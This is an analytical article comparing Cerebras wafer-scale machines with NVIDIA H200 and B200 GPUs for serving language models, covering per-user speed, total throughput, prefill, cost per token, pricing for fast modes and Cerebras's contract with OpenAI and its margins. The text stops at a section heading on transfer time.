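MeshRT was presented by He and colleagues at SOSP, an operating-systems conference, in September 2026. They revised the paper in November. They compared CS-3 systems with NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. A CS-3 is rated at 27 kW and an eight-GPU H200 server at 10.2 kW, so they matched each CS-3 with 20 GPUs. The GPUs ran SGLang, another common serving program. Requests had a context of about 4,000 tokens.

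In the low-latency setting, each stage of the wafer pipeline processed one request at a time. For the GPUs, the researchers split the model across whatever number gave the fastest answer. All figures are in output tokens per second.

| Model | Wafers / H200s | Per user: wafers | Per user: H200s | Total: wafers | Total: H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 / 40 | 2,163 | 355 | 22,990 | 1,774 |
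| gpt-oss-20b | 4 / 80 | 2,770 | 393 | 64,622 | 7,859 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 / 120 | 1,085 | 243 | 6,207 | 3,640 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 / 160 | 1,647 | 276 | 58,305 | 5,523 |

Each user's answer came 4.5 to 7 times as fast on the wafers, and the total output was 1.7 to 13 times as high.

In the throughput setting, both sides processed more requests at once. The wafers were still 3.7 to 8.4 times as fast for each user, but their lead in total output mostly disappeared.

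| Model | Per user: wafers | Per user: H200s | Total: wafers | Total: H200s | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,393 | 165 | 29,686 | 13,193 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 910 | 193 | 172,614 | 123,454 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 419 | 114 | 63,274 | 109,888 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 564 | 107 | 158,701 | 137,536 | 1.2 |

The GPUs were faster at prefill, as one would expect for a task dominated by arithmetic. In the throughput setting, they processed 9 to 22 times as many prompt tokens in total. A single user would barely notice the difference, since in the low-latency setting a 4,000-token prompt to gpt-oss-120b took about 0.13 seconds on the wafers and 0.07 on the GPUs. But an operator serving many users would need far more time to process all their prompts on the wafers.

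The GPUs' lead in prefill is larger than the difference in peak arithmetic explains. Twenty H200s have about 20 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic and a WSE-3 has 15.6, so the GPUs should be about 1.3 times as fast. On Qwen3.5-9B, which ran at 16 bits, the GPUs reached roughly two thirds of their peak and the wafers about 9%. Better software could probably narrow the gap somewhat, although He and colleagues describe the wafer's disadvantage as structural.

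### How much of this is projection?

The wafer results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-35B were calculated from parts timed on two wafers. Even for the two smaller models, He and colleagues assembled the result from timed parts.

Data transfer between wafers is the step most open to doubt. The researchers found that it added less than 1% to the time per token. By their figures, gpt-oss-120b takes 607 microseconds per token, and eight transfers at the CS-3's usual delay of 5 microseconds would add 40 microseconds, or nearly 7%. If the projection leaves most of that out, the true speed is closer to 1,550 tokens per second than 1,647, which wouldn't change the comparison much.

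The GPU totals are projections too. The researchers measured one copy of the model on one or more GPUs and multiplied the result by the number of copies the full set of GPUs could hold. This shortcut is reasonable because separate copies hardly need to communicate.

Matching by power matters more. The conference version of the paper matched chip area instead. A WSE-3 has the area of about 57 H200 dies, and counting 57 GPUs per wafer would make the GPU totals above 2.8 times as high. The wafers' total output would range from 0.6 to 4.6 times that of the GPUs in the low-latency setting, and from 0.2 to 0.8 times in the throughput setting. Power is the better basis for an operator whose data centre has a fixed power supply, but the ratings are maximums for each machine, and nobody measured their actual draw during these tests.

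### The GPUs had very few users

The GPUs' low-latency totals are low largely because the GPUs were serving very few requests. Dividing 5,523 tokens per second by 276 per user gives 20 simultaneous requests on 160 GPUs, or one for every eight. The eight wafers were serving about 35. Most of the wafers' 10.6-fold lead in total output on gpt-oss-120b therefore comes from their sixfold lead in speed per user, since the two systems were serving similar numbers of users.

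GPUs can produce much more total output if each user accepts a somewhat lower speed. InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, tests GPUs at many levels of load, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. On gpt-oss-120b, SemiAnalysis measured 2,879 tokens per second per H200 when each user received 199. The 2,879 figure includes prompt tokens, so only a ninth of it, or 320, is output. At that rate, 160 H200s would produce about 51,000 output tokens per second while also processing all the prompts. That is nine times the total output in the low-latency test, and nearly the wafers' level, with each user's speed 28% lower.

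The throughput setting doesn't test heavily loaded GPUs either. The same division gives two requests per GPU for Qwen3.5-9B and eight for each of the other models, far fewer than operators run when they want cheap tokens. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) reports results for a single H200 running gpt-oss-120b, with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. The last column multiplies those results by 160 to represent 160 GPUs.

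| Requests on one H200 | Per-user speed | Output of one H200 | Output of 160 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 95 | 760 | 122,000 |
| 16 | 73 | 1,168 | 187,000 |
| 32 | 51 | 1,632 | 261,000 |
| 128 | 21 | 2,668 | 427,000 |

At eight requests, Signal65's result is close to the 860 tokens per second per GPU that He and colleagues report, so their GPU measurements look sound. But at sixteen requests the GPUs already pass the wafers' 159,000, and at 128 they produce 2.7 times as much. Signal65's contexts were about half as long, which helps the GPUs a little.

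He and colleagues' GPU totals, which they call an optimistic upper bound, are an upper bound only on how well copies scale, with the number of requests per GPU held fixed. The throughput test shows that wafers have about the same throughput as H200s of equal power when the GPUs are lightly loaded, while giving each user several times the speed.

The tests also used mostly short contexts, while coding agents often send around 100,000 tokens. The researchers tested contexts that long only on gpt-oss-20b, with one request at a time. The model's speed fell gradually up to about 103,000 tokens and then stayed nearly flat. With many such requests at once, the wafers would run short of memory well before the GPUs.

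### Blackwell GPUs move the comparison

The H200 is two generations behind Rubin. InferenceX has results for the H200's successor, the B200, on gpt-oss-120b, the only one of the four models that allows a close comparison. (For Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis tests a much larger version, with 397 billion parameters.) At the same per-user speed, a B200 has 5.3 to 6 times the throughput of an H200. The B200 uses more power, so its throughput per megawatt is 4.3 to 4.8 times the H200's.

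The table compares the results at the same total power, about 216 kW, which is the rating of eight CS-3s. This would power about 126 B200s at 1.7 kW each, a figure inferred from SemiAnalysis's figures. The B200 rows use data from SemiAnalysis and from its comparison of the B200 with NVIDIA's GB200 rack, and like the wafer rows, they count only output tokens.

| System, running gpt-oss-120b | Requests generating at once | Per-user speed | Total output per second |
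|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CS-3s, low-latency setting | 35 | 1,647 | 58,000 |
| 8 CS-3s, throughput setting | 280 | 564 | 159,000 |
| 126 B200s | 270 | 330 | 89,000 |
| 126 B200s | 770 | 243 | 187,000 |
| 126 B200s | 6,000 | 86 | 519,000 |

The wafers lose their lead over the B200 in total output when speed drops to about 250 tokens per second per user. At 86 tokens per second per user, which is still faster than anyone can read, the GPUs produce more than three times the wafers' best total output. The comparison puts the GPUs at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had to process long prompts at the same time, while the wafer figures cover only decode.

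The table also puts the wafers at a disadvantage because MeshRT is research software that uses their memory inefficiently. Cerebras may get considerably more throughput from the same hardware, but it hasn't published a total for gpt-oss-120b that could replace He and colleagues' figure.

A B200's throughput falls steeply as each user's speed rises, which matters for users who want 500 or 1,000 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, whose newest run is from June 2026, reports 44,489 tokens per second per GPU, including prompt tokens, when each user gets 50 tokens per second. At 330 per user, the GPU's throughput drops to 6,328, about a seventh as much for 6.6 times the speed. If that decline continued, very little throughput would remain at 564 per user. Xie and colleagues write that Cerebras's speeds are "literally off the chart" compared with the accelerators they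 benchmark.

On the same model, each GPU in NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack has 7.4 to 9.9 times the throughput of an H200, with the largest advantage at the highest speed. Those runs date from January 2026. The ratio may be too high, because InferenceX counts only some of the GPUs when a system separates prefill from decode, and the GB200 results may come from such a system. At 330 tokens per second per user, a GB200 GPU has 41% more throughput than a B200.

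Heavily batched GPUs produce even more output for the same power. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the cloud company Lambda ran gpt-oss-120b on four Blackwell Ultra GPUs and reported 60,220 tokens per second, or about 15,000 per GPU. This was in the "offline" test, where all requests are available from the start and response time doesn't matter. In the "server" test, where requests arrive over time, the total was 53,463. He and colleagues' best result works out to about 20,000 tokens per second per wafer, and about a dozen of these GPUs could run on the power one CS-3 uses. For the same power, GPUs optimized only for throughput therefore produce roughly nine times as many tokens, though the workloads differ too much for this figure to be exact.

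### How fast are the public services?

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tests models as customers receive them. Its standard speed test sends a request with 10,000 input tokens and measures how many tokens per second arrive after the first piece of the answer. This is the speed for one user. The hardware's total output can't be calculated from it, because the number of other customers using the service at the same time is unknown.

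In 2026, Artificial Analysis measured gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras at 1,647 tokens per second with the high reasoning setting and 1,779 with the low setting. The high-setting figure matches He and colleagues' projection to the nearest token, which must be partly luck, since the context length and software both differed.

The latest results, from autumn 2026, are times to finish an average task from Artificial Analysis's intelligence tests rather than raw speeds. They are averaged over single requests and longer agent sessions, and include the wait for the first token. The times come from Artificial Analysis's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and the speeds come from the earlier test at the same reasoning setting.

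| Service | Hardware | Per-user speed, tokens/s | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Wafers | 1,647 | 0.9 |
| SambaNova | Its own AI chips | 701 | 3.0 |
| Groq | Small SRAM chips | 473 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft Azure | GPUs | not in the top three | 3.8 |
| Crusoe | GPUs | not in the top three | 4.8 |

Cerebras finished about four times as fast as Groq or Azure. Groq's design can plausibly approach wafer speed, but Groq built up its cloud on its first-generation chips, which have less than half the memory of the LP30.

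Artificial Analysis doesn't list the hardware behind the GPU services, so its results don't show which of them run on Blackwell. Azure and Crusoe both rent out several generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The InferenceX results are therefore a better guide to Blackwell, and the service results are a better guide to what a customer can buy.

Some GPU services have been much faster than Azure. In an earlier test in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put two of them, Eigen AI and Fireworks, at 681 and 615 tokens per second. Cerebras reached 1,652 in the same test, only 2.4 times as fast as Eigen AI. The two GPU speeds are about twice the highest B200 result above. Speculative decoding or very light loads could explain them, and in either case an operator couldn't infer from them how many customers the hardware can serve at that speed.

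The same model performs better on some services than on others. Artificial Analysis compares each service's answers with those of a reference version. Crusoe scores 100% of the reference, Azure 97%, Cerebras 92% and Groq 90%. The differences could come from number formats, settings or software faults. Repeating failed tasks may use up some of the time that a faster service saves.

### Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second

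Gpt-oss-120b activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token, so it is fast on almost any hardware. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters in total, is a harder test. Cerebras reports that Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on its wafers, again with 10,000 input tokens. The test ran on 6 May 2026 through a private endpoint that ordinary customers couldn't use, so the machines may have been handling almost no other requests. The figure is still good evidence of the speed one user can get from a trillion-parameter model on wafers.

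Cerebras wrote that its May result was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest GPU cloud, which implies about 146 tokens per second for that cloud. Five days later, a chart from Artificial Analysis showed CoreWeave (2026) at 205, reducing Cerebras's lead to 4.8 times. A later Artificial Analysis ranking, *Kimi K2.6 API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, lists Nebius as the fastest service at 226; Cerebras's May result was 4.3 times as fast. Cerebras isn't among the five fastest services in that ranking, presumably because its version was open only to selected business customers.

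Cerebras also compared the time taken for complete responses. Its wafers took 5.6 seconds to process the prompt, reason and write a 500-token answer. Moonshot AI, which made the model, took 163.7 seconds, or 29 times as long, but its service ranked eighth of eleven in CoreWeave's chart, at 48 tokens per second. At 981 tokens per second, Cerebras needed about half a second to write the 500-token answer. The rest of the 5.6 seconds went on prefill, network delays and reasoning, so faster output helps most with models that reason at length before answering.

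Cerebras also compared the 981 tokens per second with 181 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference reflects the models as well as the hardware, and Google doesn't publish the size of its model.

Kimi K2.6's total throughput has been measured only on GPUs, so there is no comparable figure for Cerebras. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, each GPU in a GB300 rack handles 5,601 tokens per second, about 620 of them output, at a speed of 50 tokens per second per user.

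### Cerebras's figures for the CS-4

StorageReview reports Cerebras's claim that the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on gpt-oss-120b. Cerebras attributes its speed comparison to Artificial Analysis and its own tests in August 2026, but doesn't give the context length or number of users for the 4,400 figure.

It is plausible as a best case. Doubling the clock would raise the speeds measured on Cerebras's service to about 3,300 to 3,600. The company would need a further gain of a quarter to a third, perhaps from faster links between wafers, shorter prompts or better speculative decoding.

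Customers will probably get less than the stated CS-4 speed. When gpt-oss-120b came out, Cerebras (2025) advertised up to 3,000 tokens per second on its service. A year later, Artificial Analysis measured a little under 60% of that. The same shortfall on the CS-4 would give around 2,500 tokens per second, still much faster than every other service tested.

In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras also advertises the CS-4 as "up to 30x faster" than GPU systems. The Next Web points out that this compares per-user speed on a single model, gpt-oss-120b, with GPU systems that Cerebras doesn't name. If the CS-4's 4,400 tokens per second is 30 times faster, the GPUs ran at about 147. That is a normal speed for a GPU serving many customers cheaply, but GPUs can run faster.

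| GPU result on gpt-oss-120b | Tokens/s per user | CS-4 claim is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Cerebras's claim | 147 | 30 times |
| B200, fastest InferenceX result above | 330 | 13 times |
| Eigen AI's service, early 2026 | 681 | 6.5 times |

Cerebras could have made the same claim about its older CS-3, because the result depends so heavily on the choice of rival. In Artificial Analysis's test at the high reasoning setting, Cerebras was already about 30 times as fast as the slowest of 16 services.

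Cerebras claims more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters, a figure it extrapolated from internal tests. Of its headline figures for the CS-4, only the tenfold gain in throughput per watt concerns output for many users, and that gain is partly projected.

Artificial Analysis has built a test, AgentPerf, that could check that gain. It replays coding sessions with up to 200 turns and more than 100,000 tokens of context, adding users until the system can no longer keep up. For gpt-oss-120b, the required speeds include 100 and 250 tokens per second per user, and at least three quarters of requests must meet them. Artificial Analysis designed the test for SRAM-only machines as well as GPUs, and reports the number of users per accelerator and per kilowatt. NVIDIA already uses AgentPerf to advertise gains of up to 20 times over its earlier generations, but the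 gpt-oss-120b results are still listed as "coming soon".

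## What does a token cost on each design?

A machine costs its operator money every second, whether or not anyone is using it. Dividing that cost by the tokens the operator sells gives the cost of a token:

cost per token = (hardware cost per second + power and building cost per second) ÷ tokens sold per second

The hardware cost per second is the purchase price divided by the machine's working life. For cost per token, the token count includes only tokens that someone pays for, so it excludes rejected guesses in speculative decoding.

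The cost of a token depends on the speed each user gets. In SemiAnalysis's InferenceX results for gpt-oss-120b, a token from a B200 costs nearly six times as much at 330 tokens per second per user as at 86, because the same GPUs produce far fewer tokens in total. Utilisation, the share of its capacity that an operator sells, matters just as much. A machine that is busy half the time costs twice as much per token as one that is always busy. A company can therefore look cheaper in almost any comparison by choosing a speed at which its rival's tokens are expensive and assuming that its own machines are always full.

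### What is in a CS-3's $450,000?

In May 2026, Xie and colleagues estimated that a CS-3's parts cost $450,000. The processed wafer accounts for about $20,000 of that, or 4%.

The total includes a memory server, an ordinary two-processor computer with 6 TB of DRAM that stores KV caches when they don't fit on the wafer. The analysts raised their estimate from $350,000 because memory prices began to rise sharply in late 2025. The higher DRAM prices added five times the cost of the wafer.

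Most of the remaining cost is for parts that only Cerebras uses. Xie and colleagues think Vicor's power modules cost nearly as much per machine as TSMC's share. The cooling system is also custom-made, and they say some of the masks are too. Twelve programmable chips convert the wafer's own signals to Ethernet. Cerebras assembles the machines itself instead of paying a contract manufacturer, so it can't share the cost of tools and staff with a manufacturer's other customers.

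Even a far worse wafer yield would add little to the total. If TSMC had to make two wafers for every usable one, the cost of the parts would rise by 4%, to $470,000. If only one wafer in four were usable, it would rise by 13%, to $510,000. A failure after assembly would be much more expensive than a bad wafer. If one finished machine in ten failed and Cerebras could save none of its parts, each working machine would cost an extra $50,000.

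### Eight wafers running gpt-oss-120b

The MeshRT projections by He and colleagues for gpt-oss-120b on eight CS-3s can be used to turn these parts into a cost per token. The model is a realistic choice because, according to Xie and colleagues, it has the same architecture as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, an OpenAI coding model that runs on Cerebras.

The parts for eight machines cost $3.6 million. Spread over four years, or about 126 million seconds, that is 2.85 cents per second. At the low-latency setting's 58,305 tokens per second, the hardware costs $0.49 per million tokens.

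For eight CS-3s, power and the building add an estimated 1.8 cents per second. The machines are rated at 216 kW in total, and the table uses a rate of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which about 10 cents is for electricity and cooling and 20 cents is for the building. Prices vary a lot between sites, and the machines may draw less than their rated power.

| | Low-latency setting | Throughput setting |
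|---|---|---|
| Per-user speed, tokens/s | 1,647 | 564 |
| Total output, tokens/s | 58,305 | 158,701 |
| Parts, per million tokens | $0.49 | $0.18 |
| Power and building, per million tokens | $0.31 | $0.11 |
| Total | $0.80 | $0.29 |

These costs hold only if the machines run at full load for four years and do nothing but decode. They exclude Cerebras's spending on assembly, research and staff.

### The same money spent on GPUs

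A fair comparison needs purchase prices, because a GPU buyer pays for NVIDIA's profit as well as the parts. Xie and colleagues price a wafer system at a round $1 million and equate it with two servers holding 16 NVIDIA GPUs in total, which puts each GPU at $62,500, including its share of the server. They also compare 24 CS-3s with five GPU racks, which works out to 15 GPUs per CS-3 and is roughly consistent with the first comparison.

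The $1 million price may be a little high. Cerebras's gross margin on hardware, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 41% in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026). If the $450,000 of parts were the only direct cost, that margin would imply a price of about $760,000. Assembly and testing also cost money, so the real price is probably between $760,000 and $1 million.

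At $1 million each, eight CS-3s cost as much as 128 GPUs and draw as much power as 126 B200s. The table assumes a four-year life and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour for both.

| System at full load | Per-user speed | Total output per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CS-3s, low-latency setting | 1,647 | 58,000 | $1.40 |
| 8 CS-3s, throughput setting | 564 | 159,000 | $0.51 |
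| 126 B200s | 330 | 89,000 | $0.90 |
| 126 B200s | 243 | 187,000 | $0.43 |
| 126 B200s | 86 | 519,000 | $0.15 |

GPUs cost less than a third as much as wafers for a customer who accepts 86 tokens per second. Wafers are cheaper for a customer who wants more than about 300, though there is no B200 result to compare them with at 1,000.

The result of the closest comparison depends on the CS-3's purchase price. At $760,000 per CS-3, the throughput setting would cost $0.42 per million tokens instead of $0.51. That is slightly cheaper than B200s running at 243 tokens per second, and each user would get more than twice the speed. The two systems cost the same per token when a CS-3 is priced at about $790,000.

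On Xie and colleagues' figures, $1 million buys about 50 of NVIDIA's LP30s, which are small Groq SRAM chips, at $20,000 each. Together they have 25 GB of SRAM, compared with 44 GB on the wafer, so SRAM is cheaper on the wafer. The analysts call these round numbers, though, and nobody has published the LP30 throughput needed to calculate a cost per token.

### The cost of reading the prompt

The biggest problem with this comparison is that the wafer costs so far cover only decode, while the B200s in the table also processed about 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 output tokens.

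He and colleagues put the prefill throughput of eight wafers at 338,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b. At the $1 million price, a million prompt tokens would cost $0.24, almost half as much as a million output tokens. On the H200s in the same test, prefill was 54 times as fast as decode, so a prompt token cost about 2% as much as an output token.

If the wafers had to handle the same mix as the B200s, each million output tokens would come with eight million prompt tokens:

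8 × $0.24 + $0.51 = $2.44

That is nearly six times the B200s' cost at 243 tokens per second, and 2.7 times their cost at 330.

Cerebras's own software may be much faster at prefill, since MeshRT left most of the wafer's arithmetic capacity unused. If Cerebras processed prompts four times as fast, the cost would fall from $2.44 to about $1.00. Operators can also avoid much of the prefill by keeping the KV caches of earlier prompts, since a coding agent resends mostly the same text at each step. But prefill for long new prompts is still expensive on a wafer.

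### Idle hours

The table assumes full load, which no operator achieves. If both systems sold half their capacity, every cost would double and the ranking would stay the same, but it could change if one system's capacity were easier to sell than the other's.

Suppose an operator sells 80% of its B200s' capacity but only 40% of its wafers', because fewer customers pay for speed. A million tokens would cost $0.54 on the GPUs at 243 tokens per second and $1.28 on the wafers in their throughput setting, again counting only decode for the wafers. Tokens from the wafers would cost 140% more than tokens from the GPUs, compared with 20% more if the operator sold the same share of both.

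Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, writes that operators can move GPUs between training, inference and reinforcement learning as demand changes. Harris works for NVIDIA and gives no utilisation figures, but the point is sound. A B200 can also serve fast requests during the day and switch to large batches at night, when it produces nearly six times as many tokens. The wafers gain less from switching, because their throughput setting produces only 2.7 times as many tokens as their low-latency setting.

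An operator can also fill quiet hours by offering discounts on requests that can wait. For its newest models, OpenAI charges 30% less for requests that can wait two hours and 40% less for those that can wait eight, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. Wafers could handle these requests too, but they would compete with GPUs on the work GPUs do most cheaply.

### Large models

Gpt-oss-120b is small by the standards of 2026. In Xie and colleagues' comparison for DeepSeek V4, the 24 CS-3s have 1.06 TB of memory in total, while the five GPU racks have 100 TB for the same price, so a gigabyte costs about 95 times as much on a wafer as on the GPU racks.

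The gap is even larger for the memory left to hold KV caches. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 0.8 TB, which leaves at most 0.26 TB for caches on the wafers. Each rack has over 19 TB left after storing its own copy of the weights, so the five racks together have more than 95 TB, over 350 times as much as the wafers for the same money.

The cost per token depends on speed as well as memory capacity, and we can estimate it roughly for Kimi K3 using both. At 256,000 tokens of context, each request needs about 3.5 GB of cache.

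K3's 59 wafers can hold 190 such requests. If each request ran at 1,000 tokens per second, a speed only the CS-4 can reach, the system would produce 190,000 tokens per second. At an assumed price of $1 million per wafer and a power draw of 45 kW each, the tokens would cost $3.60 per million.

Memory bandwidth limits the throughput of a Blackwell Ultra rack. The rack can read 576 TB per second, so if each user receives 50 tokens per second, it can read 11.5 TB between one token and the next. The weights take up about 1.5 TB of that, and the rest is enough for the caches of 2,800 requests. The rack would then produce about 142,000 tokens per second. At the $4.8 million price implied by Xie and colleagues' comparison, and assuming 2 kW per GPU, a million tokens would cost $0.35.

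So tokens from wafers would cost ten times as much and be generated twenty times as fast. Both costs are minimums, since they leave out prefill and assume that the hardware reaches its theoretical limits. The GPU estimate is probably further below the true cost, because it ignores a lot of arithmetic that K3's compressed cache requires. Shorter requests would lower both costs, because each system could serve more people.

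Xie and colleagues expected something similar for OpenAI. They wrote in May that running a model of more than a trillion parameters with a long context on Cerebras would mean accepting high costs, charging a large premium and getting fewer than 1,000 tokens per second. Three months later, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026).

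### What do customers pay for speed?

A wafer-scale machine can be more expensive and still be more profitable if customers pay enough for faster answers. AI companies have begun to sell the same model at several speeds, with a different price for each.

| Service | Speed, compared with standard | Price, compared with standard | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times, later about 1.75 | 6 times | not stated |
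| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times | 6 times | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 14 times | not published at launch | Cerebras |

Xie and colleagues found that Opus 4.6's fast mode had slowed from over 100 tokens per second to about 70, while the standard mode stayed near 40. Anthropic kept the fast mode's price at six times the standard rate, and the analysts believe it was the company's most profitable product.

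OpenAI's prices are of limited use as evidence of what a token costs on a wafer. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens at the standard speed and $300 in Ultrafast mode, but Harris confirms that the Ultrafast version runs on Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI introduced Ultrafast in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran on Cerebras. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had published no price for that version in August.

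The newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens at standard speed. Its Ultrafast mode costs three times as much until the end of February 2027 and six times as much after that. OpenAI doesn't name the hardware in its price list. The temporary discount suggests that OpenAI doesn't yet know how much demand there will be at the full price.

OpenAI also sells a Fast mode between the two, at twice the standard price. It runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. A modest increase in speed from a GPU therefore doesn't always cost much extra, and Anthropic probably based its sixfold price for a similar increase more on what customers would pay than on what the speed cost.

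Serving gpt-oss-120b on B200s at 330 tokens per second instead of 86 makes each token cost 5.8 times as much, so charging six times the price would barely keep the operator's percentage margin. On wafers, a token served at 564 tokens per second costs only 3.3 times as much as a B200 token at 86, so an operator who could charge six times the price would earn a much better margin than on the slow tokens.

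That holds only if the wafers don't have to read long prompts. With prefill at MeshRT's speed, the wafer token costs 16 times as much as the slow B200 token, which no published premium would cover. Usual prompt pricing makes this worse for Cerebras. OpenAI charges a fifth as much for an input token as for an output token, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it charges a twentieth of the input price for cached input. Those prices leave a comfortable profit on hardware where reading a prompt token costs 2% as much as generating an output token, but they would lose money, relative to output, on hardware where it costs nearly half as much.

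The premium for speed may not last, either. GPU operators have an incentive to earn it by serving models faster, and OpenAI used its own models to speed up the software behind GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. Every such improvement lowers the premium Cerebras can charge.

### What is OpenAI paying for 750 megawatts?

OpenAI's contract is the best evidence of what a large, well-informed buyer pays for wafers. Cerebras will install the equipment in stages from 2026 to 2028. Each stage runs for three to four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five. OpenAI also has the option to buy another 1.25 GW.

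At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted work still to deliver, essentially all of it for OpenAI. Spread over 750 MW, that is $32.8 million per megawatt, or about $886,000 for each CS-3 at 27 kW. If OpenAI ran gpt-oss-120b on those machines at full load for four years, it would pay $0.35 per million tokens in the throughput setting and $0.96 in the low-latency setting. With a three-year term, the figures rise to $0.47 and $1.28.

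The four-year figures are about 30% below the earlier estimates of $0.51 and $1.40, which included power and a purchase price of $1 million. Either OpenAI got a good price for a very large order, or the $24.6 billion leaves out some of what it pays. Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for rent, electricity, building work and security. If these payments are not part of the $24.6 billion, the throughput figure rises from $0.35 to about $0.47.

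Two other details could change the estimate. If the 750 MW includes power for cooling, the contract covers fewer machines and each costs more. Cerebras will also presumably deliver much of the capacity as CS-4s. At 45 kW per wafer, the same price per megawatt would be nearly $1.5 million per wafer, but each wafer could produce up to twice as many tokens, so the cost per token could fall by up to about 17%.

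OpenAI also gets part of its money back in shares. Cerebras gave it a warrant to buy 33.4 million shares at a fixed price of a thousandth of a cent each. OpenAI receives the shares in steps as Cerebras delivers capacity and reaches other targets, and it receives some of them only if OpenAI takes the extra 1.25 GW. Cerebras valued the warrant at $82.02 per share, or $2.7 billion in total, which is roughly a tenth of the expected revenue. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes a listing price of $150 to $160 per share. At that price, the shares would be worth over $5 billion, a fifth of the contract.

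OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, though Cerebras owes no interest on whatever it repays in computing capacity. A contract with this many parts doesn't have a single price per token. The shares and the loan also make OpenAI more than an ordinary customer, so its willingness to sign is weaker evidence of the value of fast tokens than the $20 billion headline figure suggests.

### Cerebras's margins

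Cerebras's accounts show a gross margin of 45% in the first quarter of 2026, with 41% on hardware and 49% on cloud services. About 51 cents of every dollar that cloud customers spent therefore went on direct costs such as machines, buildings and power.

The margin has fallen since then, mainly because Cerebras didn't have enough capacity for its customers and began renting back machines it had earlier installed for one of them, which has little to do with the chip's design. Quartz (2026) reported that the company expected the rentals to take 10 to 15 percentage points off its cloud margin for the rest of the year. That figure refers to what Cerebras calls its core margin, which excludes some accounting items.

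In August, Cerebras (2026) forecast a core gross margin of 38% to 40% for the third quarter. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reported a gross margin of 20% for that quarter, compared with the 35.7% that analysts expected. It doesn't specify whether the 20% is the core margin or the margin under standard accounting rules, so the figure may not be comparable with Cerebras's forecast.

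Under standard accounting rules, Cerebras subtracts the value of its customers' warrants from revenue, which lowers its gross margin but doesn't change what the machines cost to run. 24/7 Wall St. put the deduction at $36.4 million for the quarter, on reported revenue of $210.8 million. If the 20% gross margin is the standard figure, Cerebras made a gross profit of about $42 million. Adding the warrants back raises that to $79 million on revenue of $247 million, a margin of 32%. If 20% is already the core figure, the company reached only about half of its forecast, and its costs rose far more than it had planned.

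Reimbursed rent and electricity can also distort the margin. Cerebras counts OpenAI's reimbursements as revenue but makes no profit on them, so the margin falls as they grow, even if each machine earns as much as before.

Cerebras's long-term target is a gross margin of at least 60%. With $450,000 of parts and no other direct costs, it would have to charge over $1.1 million for a CS-3 instead of about $760,000. The throughput setting would then cost a buyer $0.56 per million tokens instead of $0.42, which is more than B200s cost at 243 tokens per second. Cerebras could also reach the target by getting more tokens out of each machine. The CS-4's doubled clock speed would help, as long as its new power system doesn't cost too much.

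## Why are wafers and GPUs now being paired?

Cerebras can also get more tokens out of each wafer by moving prefill to other chips. With eight prompt tokens for every output token, wafers running gpt-oss-120b at MeshRT's speeds would spend about 79% of their time on prefill. GPUs using the same power do prefill 22 times as fast. During 2026 Cerebras made agreements with Amazon, AMD and NVIDIA to run prefill on their chips.

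### One request on two machines

This arrangement is called disaggregated inference. A scheduler sends each request to a group of GPUs, preferably one that already holds the KV cache for the start of the prompt. The GPUs run the prompt through the model, which produces the cache and the first token of the answer. Software then copies the cache over a network to the wafers, sending each wafer the keys and values for the layers it holds. The wafers produce the rest of the answer. The GPU group and the set of wafers each need their own copy of the model's weights.

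Operators first split prompt processing and answer generation between separate GPUs. A machine that does both jobs can interrupt other users' answers while it processes a long new prompt. AWS's *Disaggregated Inference [BETA]*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, explains that removing these interruptions shortens the gap between tokens. The operator can use the time saved to serve larger batches at the same speed. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) traces the idea to DistServe, a 2024 study that found separate machines could help a service meet its speed targets for both the first token and later ones.

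Pairing GPUs with wafers also lets the GPUs do the arithmetic-heavy prefill and the wafers do only decode, which benefits from their fast memory.

Splitting the work doesn't always help. The software company Modular measured losses of 20% to 30% when the workload was too small or the GPUs weren't set up for it. It also found that processing a prompt on the decode machine is often faster when the prompt is short or most of its cache is already there.

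### How long does the transfer take?

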